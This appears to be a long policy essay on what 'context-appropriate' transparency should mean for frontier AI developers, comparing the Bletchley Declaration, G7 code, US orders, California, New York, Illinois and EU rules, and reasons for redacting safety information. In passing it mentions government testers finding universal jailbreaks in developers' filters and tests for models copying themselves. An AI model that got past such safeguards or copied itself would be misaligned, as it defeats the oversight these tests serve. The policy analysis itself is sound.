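# Context-appropriate transparency requirements for private developers of frontier AI

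## What governments asked of AI companies in 2023

On 1 and 2 November 2023, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for a summit on AI safety. They agreed a short text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Among other things, it calls on the companies that build the most capable AI systems to provide more "context-appropriate" transparency about how they look for dangerous abilities in those systems and what they do about the ones they find. The governments did not explain the phrase, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have been working out what it means since.

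### Frontier AI and the companies that build it

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on very large amounts of text, images and other data, rather than from rules that programmers write by hand. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Frontier AI means general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capabilities, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them, whether or not it sells them. The governments at Bletchley defined the frontier by comparison with "today's most advanced models", so a model that qualified in 2023 may be unremarkable now. They also included narrow systems, which are built for one kind of task, if their capabilities could cause harm.

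Few organisations can afford to train frontier models, the most familiar being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Lawmakers usually identify these models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a common threshold is 10^26 operations. A good AI chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a single chip would need about 3,000 years to reach that total. Developers therefore link tens of thousands of chips and run them for weeks or months, which costs more than any university research budget can cover. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which the UK Government published the week before the summit, was intended for "a very small number of AI organisations at the cutting edge".

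These companies know a good deal about their models that nobody else does, including what data went into the training, how the model scored on tests for dangerous abilities, how it behaves before staff add the safeguards that make it refuse certain requests, and what went wrong during development. They may also use a model inside the company before any customer sees it, which is called internal deployment. Outsiders see only the finished product, with the safeguards in place, and whatever documents the company decides to publish. The UK Government called this a "large information asymmetry" and thought the speed of AI progress made it worse. It cited medicine leaflets and the nutritional tables on food packaging as ordinary examples of what documentation can do. The comparison slightly flatters the AI industry, because regulators set the format of medicine leaflets and nobody had set one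 for AI in 2023.

Developers' knowledge of their own models is also limited. The governments at Bletchley observed that the capabilities behind the gravest risks "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict", and British officials admitted that it was unclear how reliable the existing tests were. A company can be candid about its model and still be wrong about it, which is a reason to ask how a developer examines its model as well as what it has found.

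### The wording of the Bletchley Declaration

The Declaration mentions company transparency twice. The governments first state that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, and "encourage all relevant actors" to offer "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans to measure, track and curb capabilities that could do harm. Later, they list "increased transparency by private actors developing frontier AI capabilities" among the things they intend to work on themselves, along with tools for safety testing and more expertise inside government.

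The governments "encourage" companies to act, which is weaker than "resolve", the verb they use for their own future cooperation. They set no deadline or penalty for companies, and no company signed the text, so a developer that ignored the request would not break a promise or a law.

The request can surely be read as addressed to companies, since it comes straight after the sentence about developers' responsibility. But "all relevant actors" could also include a university or a state laboratory, and only the item on the governments' own work list mentions private actors.

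The governments asked these actors to be transparent about their plans. Under a literal reading, a developer could satisfy the request by publishing how it plans to test its models and respond to bad results, without ever publishing the results. People in the field now call such a standing document a safety framework. A document about one model, covering its tests and safeguards, is a model report, though companies call theirs system cards or model cards. The Bletchley request fits the framework much better than the model report. One can argue for a wider reading, because the governments also asked for accountability on the plans, and it is hard to hold anyone to a plan without learning whether they carried it out. The item about private actors does not help settle this, because it does not specify what they should be transparent about.

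The Declaration does not define "context". It uses the word "appropriate" nine times, including in "context-appropriate", which suggests that loose wording helped the drafters reach agreement. The closest it comes to an explanation is a remark that countries' approaches may differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", but that concerns government policy, not what a company should disclose. As written, "context" could mean any or all of how dangerous the model is, who is asking, how far along the model is, and which country's law applies. The text also leaves open whether the information should go to the public or only to governments.

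Some of this vagueness probably came from the range of countries involved. The UK Government (2023) announced the agreement on the first day of the summit, and both the United States and China were part of it. So were India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Kenya, Ukraine and most of the large economies of Western Europe. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. These governments have different views of what a state may demand from a company and what the public may know, so it was easier for them to agree that transparency should suit the context than it would have been to agree on the context itself.

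### The G7 code of conduct

Three more detailed documents had come out in the week before. Two of them were as voluntary as the Declaration.

In 2023, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, worked on the Hiroshima Process, named after the city where Japan hosted that year's summit. It produced a set of guiding principles and a longer code, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. In a statement reprinted in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2023), the G7 leaders welcomed both and promised to keep them under review.

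The code lists eleven actions for developers, three of which concern disclosure. Under the third action, developers should publicly report what their systems can do, where they fall short, and which uses are suitable and unsuitable. They should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, with details of the safety tests, an assessment of risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Under the fourth, they should share with other companies, governments, civil society and academics their evaluation reports and information on incidents, attempts to get round safeguards, and dangerous capabilities, whether intended or not. Under the fifth, they should disclose their policies for governing and managing risk.

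This goes well beyond Bletchley, because it covers findings about particular systems as well as plans. However, the governments asked for a public report only when a company releases a model, so a model that a company keeps for its own use would not need one. The G7 governments also did not specify which recipients should get which information. The fourth action has a long list of sensitive information and a long list of recipients, joined by "as appropriate", with a reminder to protect intellectual property. A test report that shows how to extract weapons advice from a model is on the same list as a general note about security risks. The governments promised to develop ways of monitoring whether companies followed the code, and left each jurisdiction free to implement it as it liked.

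### The British paper on who should be told what

British officials had thought more carefully about who should receive information. In September 2023, the Technology Secretary asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, and they did so on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. *Emerging processes* came out the same day as a companion for readers of those policies. It covers nine kinds of safety practice, including model reporting and information sharing.

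The officials separated information about the company from information about a model. How a company assesses risk and who inside it makes the decisions changes slowly, so they suggested an update on internal governance every twelve months or so. Information about a model falls due in stages:

- Before training, the developer would give the government a rough description of the model and its data, the computing power it planned to use and where that was, the dangerous capabilities it expected, and its reasons for thinking the training run safe enough, including evidence from smaller models.
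- During training, it would pass on test results at each checkpoint and say whether any dangerous capability had come as a surprise.
- At release, it would give the government a full account and the public a shorter one.

They then described what each audience would receive. Central government authorities would receive complete versions, and some details, such as the cybersecurity measures around a model, might go directly to the security agencies. Outside evaluators would get much of the same material, case by case. Other AI companies would get lessons learned and some facts about incidents, shared carefully so that no firm gained a commercial advantage. Customers would learn which uses the developer forbids, and the public would get summaries. This is tiered disclosure, in which different audiences receive different amounts of detail about the same matter. A trusted recipient is a regulator,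 government institute or outside evaluator that receives information the public does not.

The officials wrote that a developer might well publish summary results of its tests for dangerous capabilities, but that publishing the detailed techniques for drawing out those capabilities could be harmful. They said such details should be redacted unless publishing them would do enough to reduce the risk. Commercial secrets, such as detailed information on training data, should also be left out of the public version, though the government could share them with industry in anonymous or aggregated form. The officials also warned that overly strict rules on sharing could produce "excessive opacity", and suggested that an independent panel of experts could check companies' decisions about what to withhold.

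The UK paper comes closer than any of the other 2023 texts to explaining what "context" might mean, and its account is sensible, but it was not binding. The UK Government said it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies" and thought companies were best placed to decide which practices applied to them, so companies ultimately decided what to reveal. The paper also acknowledges that the right government bodies to receive some of this information might still be under development. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced plans for the UK's AI Safety Institute only one day before the paper was published.

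### The American reporting duty

Only the United States ordered companies to report anything. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These are, roughly, general models that could be used for seriously harmful purposes as well as useful ones. The reporting requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, an existing law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, so Biden did not need a new law from Congress.

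Companies would have to tell the federal government, on a continuing basis:

- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from intruders;
- who owned and held the model weights, which are the numbers that training produces and which anyone with a copy can use to run the model, and how they guarded them;
- how the model did in red-team tests, and what the company had done to improve the results.

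The tests were to follow guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency. Until that guidance existed, companies were to report any results they had on a few specific dangers, including whether the model made biological weapons easier to get, could find and exploit flaws in software, or could copy itself. For the time being, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations a second, at which a cluster would pass 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

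Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, the US executive order required companies to report, and the requirement covered test results as well as plans. It was much narrower in one respect, because companies had to report only to the federal government. The reporting duty gave journalists, customers and independent researchers no right to see the reports.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to his letter in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-28* (2025). A duty created by executive order lasts only as long as later presidents agree to it. In June 2026, Trump issued Executive Order 14409 after Anthropic had limited the release of a model, Mythos Preview, because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic's announcement alarmed officials in Washington, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety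 order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), but the new order relies on companies' cooperation and rules out mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also describes it as an expansion of voluntary oversight.

### What followed

At a second summit, in Seoul in 2024, companies made their own promises, which allowed them to withhold sensitive details. Binding American rules have since come from the states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws focus mainly on catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of one incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

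New York opened registration for developers on 10 November 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois legislators largely copied the California and New York laws, but their version takes effect in two waves, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also covers the differences between the laws.

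Congress has so far produced only bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count the FRONTIER Act (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026) as one of three serious proposals.

| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Voluntary pledge by companies | Still voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Voluntary way to comply with the binding EU AI Act | In use |
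| California SB 53 | September 2025 | State law | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | State law | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | State law | Most provisions start 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | None; a bill | Before Congress, in revised form |

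## What transparency is and how it differs from openness, explanation and accountability

The laws and pledges that followed Bletchley all provide for transparency, but the term covers quite different things. They are easier to compare when a transparency requirement is broken into six parts: who discloses, what they disclose, to whom, when, in what form, and how anyone can check it.

### The six parts of a transparency requirement

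Suppose a government wants to know whether new AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. It might require every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to send a government institute the full results of its biological tests. The results would be due thirty days before release, on a standard form, and the institute's staff could rerun some of the tests. Dropping any part of this rule changes what it achieves:

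- The discloser is any developer above the compute threshold. Without a threshold or some other definition, each company can decide that the rule concerns somebody else.
- The content is the full test results. If the rule asked only for "information about biological risk", a developer could send its testing plan and stop there.
- The recipient is a government institute. If developers had to publish the results instead, they would need to leave out anything useful to a weapon-maker. If the rule named no recipient, they could pick the least critical reader available.
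- The timing is thirty days before release. If the results came a month after release, the institute could still warn people, but it could no longer ask the company to wait.
- The form is a standard one. Without it, each developer would choose its own scales and summaries, and nobody could compare two models.
- The means of checking is the right to rerun tests. Without it, the institute has only the developer's word.

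Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied eighteen disclosure policies, on matters from company accounts to drinking water, and found that all of them shared five design features: a purpose, a designated discloser, a defined scope, a structure (including how often and through what channel the information is released) and enforcement. The recipient is not on their list because most of the laws they studied named nobody more specific than "the public". They saw this as a drawback because lawmakers with no particular reader in mind may not make sure that anyone can use the information.

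Enforcement also differs from checking, because a regulator can fine a company for filing nothing and still be unable to tell whether the companies that did file told the truth. Lawmakers need a purpose before they can choose the six parts sensibly, but purpose is not itself one of the parts, since two governments can want the same report for different reasons.

### Four things that people confuse with transparency

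Openness in AI usually means open weights, which anyone can download and run. The developer may still not disclose how it trained and tested the model. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, but outsiders know little about the data that made R1 good at mathematics and coding. Outsiders who have the weights can run their own tests, which is better in some ways than reading the developer's report. Weights help much less with questions about training. A model's output is poor evidence of whether a document was in its training data, because a model can memorise a document without ever reproducing it, and can produce a passage word for word that was not in the data.

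Explainability concerns why a model gave a particular output. A developer could publish everything it knows about a model and still be unable to explain one of its answers. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, recall that when Google's photo app labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, the engineers could not say precisely where the fault lay, even with complete access to the system. Conversely, a developer could explain well why a model refused one dangerous request without disclosing how often it agrees to others.

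Accountability means that someone can demand an answer from a company and impose a consequence if the answer is bad. It can exist with very little transparency. Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm its product causes even if it took every care, so a court could make a developer pay without learning how it tested the model. Conversely, a developer could publish its safety framework, break it and announce the breach, yet not have to face any consequence if no law applied. *Transparent to whom?*, an article on algorithms in public and private organisations, argues that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. That seems right, though the audience also needs some power over the company.

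Publicity concerns how much information an organisation releases. Ananny and Crawford describe an organisation that responds to a request for its records by printing all of them, on hundreds of reams of paper. Some organisations do this to hide the important page and others bury it by accident, but the reader is no better off either way. Shen and colleagues think AI developers might do something similar with training data, by listing thousands of sources without indicating which ones matter.

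### Seeing, knowing and trusting

Ananny and Crawford also object more generally to the assumption, common among people who call for transparency, that observing a system leads to understanding it and that understanding it makes it possible to govern it. They list ten ways in which this can fail. Some arise because disclosure leaves individuals to find and interpret the information, and because it achieves little against an organisation powerful enough to withstand exposure. Others arise because software keeps changing, so even the complete code and data show it only at one moment, and because its effects depend on the people and institutions around it. Ananny and Crawford would therefore examine the whole arrangement of people and machines, rather than the inside of one component.

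They were writing about demands to look inside the algorithms behind online platforms. Frontier AI laws mostly require plans, test results and incident reports, which concern how a model behaves and what its developer does. The objection to looking inside therefore has less force here, but the point about change still applies.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments in developers' public safety frameworks across versions and compared the changes with each developer's own account of its revisions. For 64% of the material changes, readers could not learn from the account what had changed and in which direction. For 30%, the account did not mention even the general kind of commitment involved. An AI model did the first round of coding and Zhu was the only human coder, so the exact figures warrant some caution. Still, although the old and new texts were public, a reader who relied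 on the developers' summaries would have missed much of what changed.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that transparency removes secrecy, but deception does more to damage trust. An organisation can publish a great deal and still lie. O'Neill thinks publication can even make people less honest, because those who know that everyone will read a report may write something bland or evasive. To place trust sensibly, people need claims they can trace to a source and check. She also wants institutions to account for their work to people with enough time and experience to judge it.

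O'Neill supports this partly by observing that public distrust grew in the same years as openness did. That observation is in tension with her doubts, in the same lectures, about whether people trust less than they used to. But the argument about checking does not depend on the historical claim. If a developer reports that its model gave testers no useful help with a dangerous virus, an ordinary reader cannot confirm it, even with a longer report, but an outside evaluator with access to the model might be able to.

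### Targeted transparency

Fung and colleagues studied what they call targeted transparency, in which a government compels an organisation to disclose specific facts for a specific purpose. They began as sceptics and came to believe that disclosure works under certain conditions. *Targeting Transparency*, a later article by Weil, Graham and Fung, describes this approach as an option for governments when rules, taxes or subsidies are impractical.

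In their account, a successful policy completes a cycle: an organisation discloses information, the people who receive it change what they do, and the organisation notices and changes its own behaviour in a way that serves the purpose of the law. Their favourite example is Los Angeles County, where restaurants have had to display a hygiene grade from A to C in the window since 1998. Diners see the grade as they choose where to eat. Early research found that restaurants with high grades earned more and those with a C earned less, and attributed cleaner kitchens and fewer hospital admissions for food-related illness to the policy.

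The cycle can break at several points. Shoppers may ignore nutrition labels, or they may respond by choosing biscuits with less sugar and more saturated fat, which does not reduce their risk of heart disease. According to Fung and colleagues, people use new information when they think it will help them get something they want, when it fits the way they already make decisions, and when they can understand it. They also need a real choice. For example, a label on a hazardous chemical is of little use to a worker who cannot easily change jobs.

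Consumer choice is a weak way to make disclosures about catastrophic risk from frontier AI effective. A diner who avoids a restaurant with a C hygiene grade reduces his own risk of getting sick. But most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not the developer's customers, and switching to another chatbot would not protect them.

Fung and colleagues also describe political routes, in which campaign groups or other intermediaries interpret the information and put pressure on the company. Disclosure can also affect the company directly. When the United States required factories to report their toxic releases, many had to set up systems to measure them for the first time. A company may also change its practices once it sees its own figures. Similarly, a developer that must report a test result has to run the test.

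### Three fallacies, and what companies posted in California

Shen and colleagues apply these ideas to laws about AI training data. They identify three fallacies and describe each as a gap. Their main example is a California law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law does not define that phrase. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists the twelve items the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information.

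OpenAI's response, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, covers all of its systems in about 250 words. It gives the size of the datasets as "trillions of tokens", a token being a fragment of text or other data. Google posted a similarly brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to its Gemini models. Anthropic, whose response was the most detailed of the three, addressed the items one by one and explained that it gathers public web pages with a general-purpose crawler, a program that visits websites and copies them. But Goodwin notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named a specific dataset. All three companies acknowledged that their data might include copyrighted material and personal information. A fourth developer, xAI, sued to block the law.

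The specification gap is the gap between a law's purpose and the facts it requires companies to disclose. An author who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her book needs to be able to ask about that book and get a yes or no. Shen and colleagues call this membership access, and no law they examined requires it. AB 2013 requires only "a high-level summary" of the data. Legislators weakened this from "a description" after opponents objected that the bill was hard to comply with and protected trade secrets too little. A legislative committee had argued that Californians need to know about training data to make informed purchases. But a buyer who wants to avoid models trained on copyrighted work cannot use the three postings to choose between the companies, because the companies all give much the same answer.

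The enforcement gap is the difference between what the law requires and what anyone can make companies do. AB 2013 does not name an agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect California's attorney general to rely on the state's general unfair competition law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. By comparison, the EU AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of its transparency provisions. Private plaintiffs in California would have to show that the failure to disclose, rather than the use of their data, had cost them money. Developers may also find it safer to give vague answers, because frank ones could help copyright owners sue them. The statements in the postings are also too vague for outsiders to check by testing the model.

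The impact gap remains even if the disclosure is accurate and a regulator enforces the law. Readers may not understand the disclosure, or may have no better product to switch to, because most developers train on as much of the internet as they can get. Companies may also reword their documents without changing their practices. Shen and colleagues suggest writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofit groups, who could explain them to everyone else. Their paper appeared the month AB 2013 took effect, so its claims about the law's impact are predictions. The case for the other two gaps is stronger because it rests on the wording of the law and the first disclosures posted under it.

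AB 2013 also shows how much the form of a disclosure matters. The law prescribes no format, and legislators worried that developers would write something too technical to be useful, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). The postings turned out to be easy to read but contained little information.

In Europe, developers have to fill in a template, and OpenAI produced seven pages about one model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text and more than a billion images. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, along with OpenAI's own crawler and three earlier models that generated artificial training data. OpenAI disclosed far more under the template than under the Californian law, but not everything the template called for. In the field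 for the most relevant domain names, it listed types of website, such as "legal and government resources", instead of domains.

The two OpenAI documents also appear to give conflicting dates. The Californian one gives about 2018 as the start of the company's data collection. The European one gives March 2013 to May 2026 as the collection period for crawled data, although OpenAI was not founded until 2015. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as the inclusion of older crawls by other organisations, but readers cannot check.

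A practical test for any disclosure is to ask what it lets different people do that they could not do before. OpenAI's Californian posting does badly on this test because a customer cannot use it to choose a product and an author cannot use it to find out whether a book was used for training. The European summary does better because it gives a regulator a dated statement about a particular model to compare with the company's records. It also names the crawler that website owners would need to block, but OpenAI already publishes that name elsewhere.

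## What "context-appropriate" can mean

The same information can be useful to one reader and dangerous to share with another. An evaluator needs the exact questions from a biological weapons test to repeat it, but a company that posted them online might help someone build a weapon. The declaration that the UK Government published at Bletchley asks for "context-appropriate" transparency for this sensible reason, but a company can also use the phrase to defend publishing very little.

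### Five kinds of context

The governments could have meant that the right amount of detail depends on the audience, the sensitivity of the information, the stage of a model's life, the size of the developer, or the jurisdiction. Later rules use all five, though some are better reasons for withholding information than others.

Audience and sensitivity need to be considered together, because how sensitive information is depends on who might read it. Publishing a method for bypassing a model's safeguards is dangerous, but a regulator may need that method to judge whether the safeguards work. Tiered disclosure, which British officials outlined in 2023, addresses both by giving a full account to a few trusted recipients and a shorter one to everyone else. Some audiences also need different information. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, archived by AGORA, covers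 what companies need to know when they build products on another developer's model.

The stage of a model's life matters because the developer's knowledge changes, and so do the decisions other people can still influence. Developers can show they comply with the EU AI Act by following Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that sign its safety and security chapter accept that the detail in their reports should be proportionate to the risk at each stage.

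Requirements vary with a developer's size mainly because of the cost of compliance. Small and medium-sized signatories of the Code may submit less detailed reports, and California requires summaries of risk assessments only from large developers. But a small company can train a dangerous model. In the text of the law, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's legislators acknowledge that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future. It is reasonable to let small developers write shorter reports, as long as they include any results that show a model is dangerous.

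Jurisdiction can restrict what a developer discloses, but it does less to justify the restriction. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is entitled to unredacted model reports from signatories unless national security laws require redactions. An American developer might therefore have to omit information from its European report that it gives the US government, even though those laws don't make the information less relevant to Europeans.

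### Who decides what is appropriate

A permissive reading of "context-appropriate" lets each company decide what suits its own context. This fits the Bletchley text, which only encourages companies to act and does not name anyone to judge the result. There is a reasonable case for this reading, since the developer knows its model best, a fixed list of disclosures can go out of date, and nobody can take back a dangerous detail once it is public. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of nine sets of rules, observes that the industry prefers flexible frameworks that leave such decisions to companies, and adds that this does not necessarily mean companies want to do less about safety.

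No company could fail this standard, since even one that published nothing could say that its context called for nothing. Disclosure under the voluntary system was also uneven. California's legislators found in 2025 that the major developers had made safety frameworks standard practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently.

On a more demanding reading, the developer starts from full disclosure, and every departure needs a reason that someone else can check. "Full disclosure" has to mean disclosing a list of specified items, such as the results of particular tests, because a training run produces more records than anyone could read and a list makes omissions visible. The person who checks can be a regulator with access to the missing passage, rather than a member of the public.

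The Code of Practice supports this reading. It defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The definition does not bind readers of the Bletchley Declaration, but it changes the question from what suits the company to whether a disclosure helps people find or reduce the risk, which outsiders can debate.

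One objection to the demanding reading is that giving reasons can also reveal information. If a developer says it removed a virus's name because its model is unusually good at working with that virus, the explanation is itself a hint. The developer can avoid this by giving the public a general reason and the regulator a specific one, if there is a regulator to receive it.

### Reasons for withholding information

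*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) reviews the risks of disclosing information about models that companies use internally. It argues that companies can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the details to trusted third parties. Much of this reasoning applies equally to released models.

The best reason to withhold information is that it would help attackers. Some details, such as a model's correct answers in a weapons test, would help someone carry out an attack, and others would help them get past the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can usually describe how it trains a model to behave well without exposing a weakness, but details of the specific monitors and filters that catch misuse may expose one. A summary works well for these safeguards, because the public can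 learn that a filter exists and how it performed in testing without learning how it works.

Keeping such details inside the company also has a drawback, since outsiders find flaws that staff miss. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their filters. According to Charnock and colleagues, the testers found several kinds of weakness, including "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. The companies then used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

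The security of model weights raises similar issues. A thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, so a detailed account of the developer's defences should stay private. Signatories of the Code of Practice have to define a security goal that states which attackers they aim to keep out. The glossary describes one class of attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation and start with no access to the company. A developer could publish a goal like that, along with an outside reviewer's opinion on whether it had met the goal, without describing its defences.

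Trade secrets deserve protection too. A trade secret is generally information, such as a training technique, that is valuable because competitors do not have it. A company that had to publish its techniques would have less reason to develop them. But most safety findings can be reported without such details. For harder cases, Charnock and colleagues suggest normalised figures. A developer could report what proportion of its computing power for running models goes to internal use, without giving the total. They also suggest that auditors and regulators learn some facts, such as how an internal model is related to the company's public ones, a little before the public does.

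The worry about speeding up competitors is partly the same commercial one, but the public also has reason to share it. If a company reveals a much faster way to train models, or evidence that it is pulling ahead, its competitors may rush and take less care. Charnock and colleagues think news of a large shift of computing power towards internal research could have this effect.

This reason is legitimate but easy to abuse, because the public cannot tell whether a missing passage was dangerous or only commercially valuable. A regulator with the full text can judge this better. Under the Code, developers should tell the AI Office about discoveries that materially change the risks, such as new ways of improving models' capabilities. Delaying disclosure is a poor remedy when people want to know how fast a company is moving now.

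Personal data come up less often, because most of these documents are about models. They matter when a report includes users' conversations or describes someone a model harmed. Removing names and reporting totals is usually enough to protect privacy. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of critical safety incidents, must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about those incidents.

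Embarrassment should not count as a reason to disclose less. A company may lose customers or attract regulators' attention over a bad test result, but disclosure is partly meant to have such consequences. The best counterargument is that a company that must publish bad news may avoid looking for it. Charnock and colleagues take this seriously, and note that confidential reviews can make companies more willing to be open. That seems a good reason to let an evaluator work in private for a time, but it is a weak reason to keep the result from regulators. A law can counter the temptation not to test by requiring the test.

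Few companies would admit to withholding a result because it was embarrassing. They are more likely to call it commercially sensitive, so a lot depends on how the rules define the permitted exceptions.

### Withholding under the Seoul, Californian and EU rules

Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, agreed to the commitments in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to the update note on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), others had joined by February 2025. In clause VII, the companies promise public transparency about how they carry out the other commitments, which concern risk assessment, danger thresholds, safeguards and internal governance. They make an exception where transparency would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive facts "to a degree disproportionate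 to the societal benefit". They should still share the details they cannot publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate".

The grammar of the exception is unclear. If the words about proportion apply only to commercial information, a company may withhold anything that increases risk at all, however useful it would be to the public. If they also apply to information that increases risk, the company has to weigh that risk against the benefit. Under either reading, the company does the weighing and does not have to disclose that it has left something out. "Sensitive commercial information" is also broader than "trade secrets", and could cover a bad safety result that would hurt sales. One merit of the clause is that a company that applied it honestly would have to publish even a commercial secret if the benefit to society were large enough.

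California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, SB 53's section on publication, is more exact. A developer may redact what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's rule for transparency reports is very similar, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

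California's list of permitted reasons for redaction does not include embarrassment or speeding up competitors, so a developer worried about competitors would have to argue that the information is a trade secret or a threat to public safety. However, the law requires only "summaries" of a model's risk assessments and their results. A developer that leaves an awkward detail out of a summary has arguably not redacted anything, so it does not have to explain the omission. The ban on materially false or misleading statements offers some protection, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The section also does not require the developer to send the unredacted text to anyone. An investigator could presumably demand it later, but no official has the job of comparing it with the published version.

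Under the Code of Practice, developers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove material to keep their safeguards and security effective or to protect sensitive commercial information, and they do not have to mention the removals. They can skip publication for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

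In California, a developer publishes unless a redaction is necessary, while in the EU it publishes only if publication is necessary. The EU wording leaves room for a signatory to argue that public summaries are never necessary, because the AI Office already has the full version. That argument would be weak, since independent researchers also help to assess risks, and signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose.

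The Code is much stricter about what the AI Office receives. Developers must give it their unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, and the full model report by the time the model goes on the market. The report contains all the test results that bear on systemic risk, explains how staff ran and scored the tests, and includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection prevents the developer from picking flattering samples, and the AI Office can ask for more. If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still send without delay its reasons for going ahead and anything it has learned that materially changes the risks.

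| | Seoul commitments | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public receives | An account of how the company carries out its commitments | Large developers' frameworks, and summaries of risk assessments for each new model | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Accepted reasons for withholding | Increased risk; sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets; developer's cybersecurity; public safety; US national security; legal compliance | Effectiveness of safeguards and security; sensitive commercial information |
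| Duty to tell the public about removals | None | Describe and justify them, as far as secrecy allows | None |
| Who receives the full version | "Trusted actors", as appropriate | Nobody, but the developer keeps it for five years | The AI Office |

A government could adopt California's rule for the public version and the EU's rule for the full one, since each is the better rule for that version.

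### A worked example

Suppose a large developer is about to release a model. It recruits 60 people with no laboratory training, gives them all internet access, and gives half of them the model with its safeguards switched off. Everyone attempts a harmless stand-in for one step in producing a dangerous virus. Twelve of the 30 people with the model succeed, compared with six of the 30 without it. With the safeguards on, the model refuses to help until a tester finds a way past them after nine hours. The developer then fixes that weakness.

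This result is easy to spin. The success rate was 20% without the model and 40% with it, but with so few people, chance could produce a gap that size. A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points in favour of the group without the model to about 43 points in favour of the group with it. The company could truthfully report "no statistically significant effect", while a critic could truthfully say that the model doubled novices' chances.

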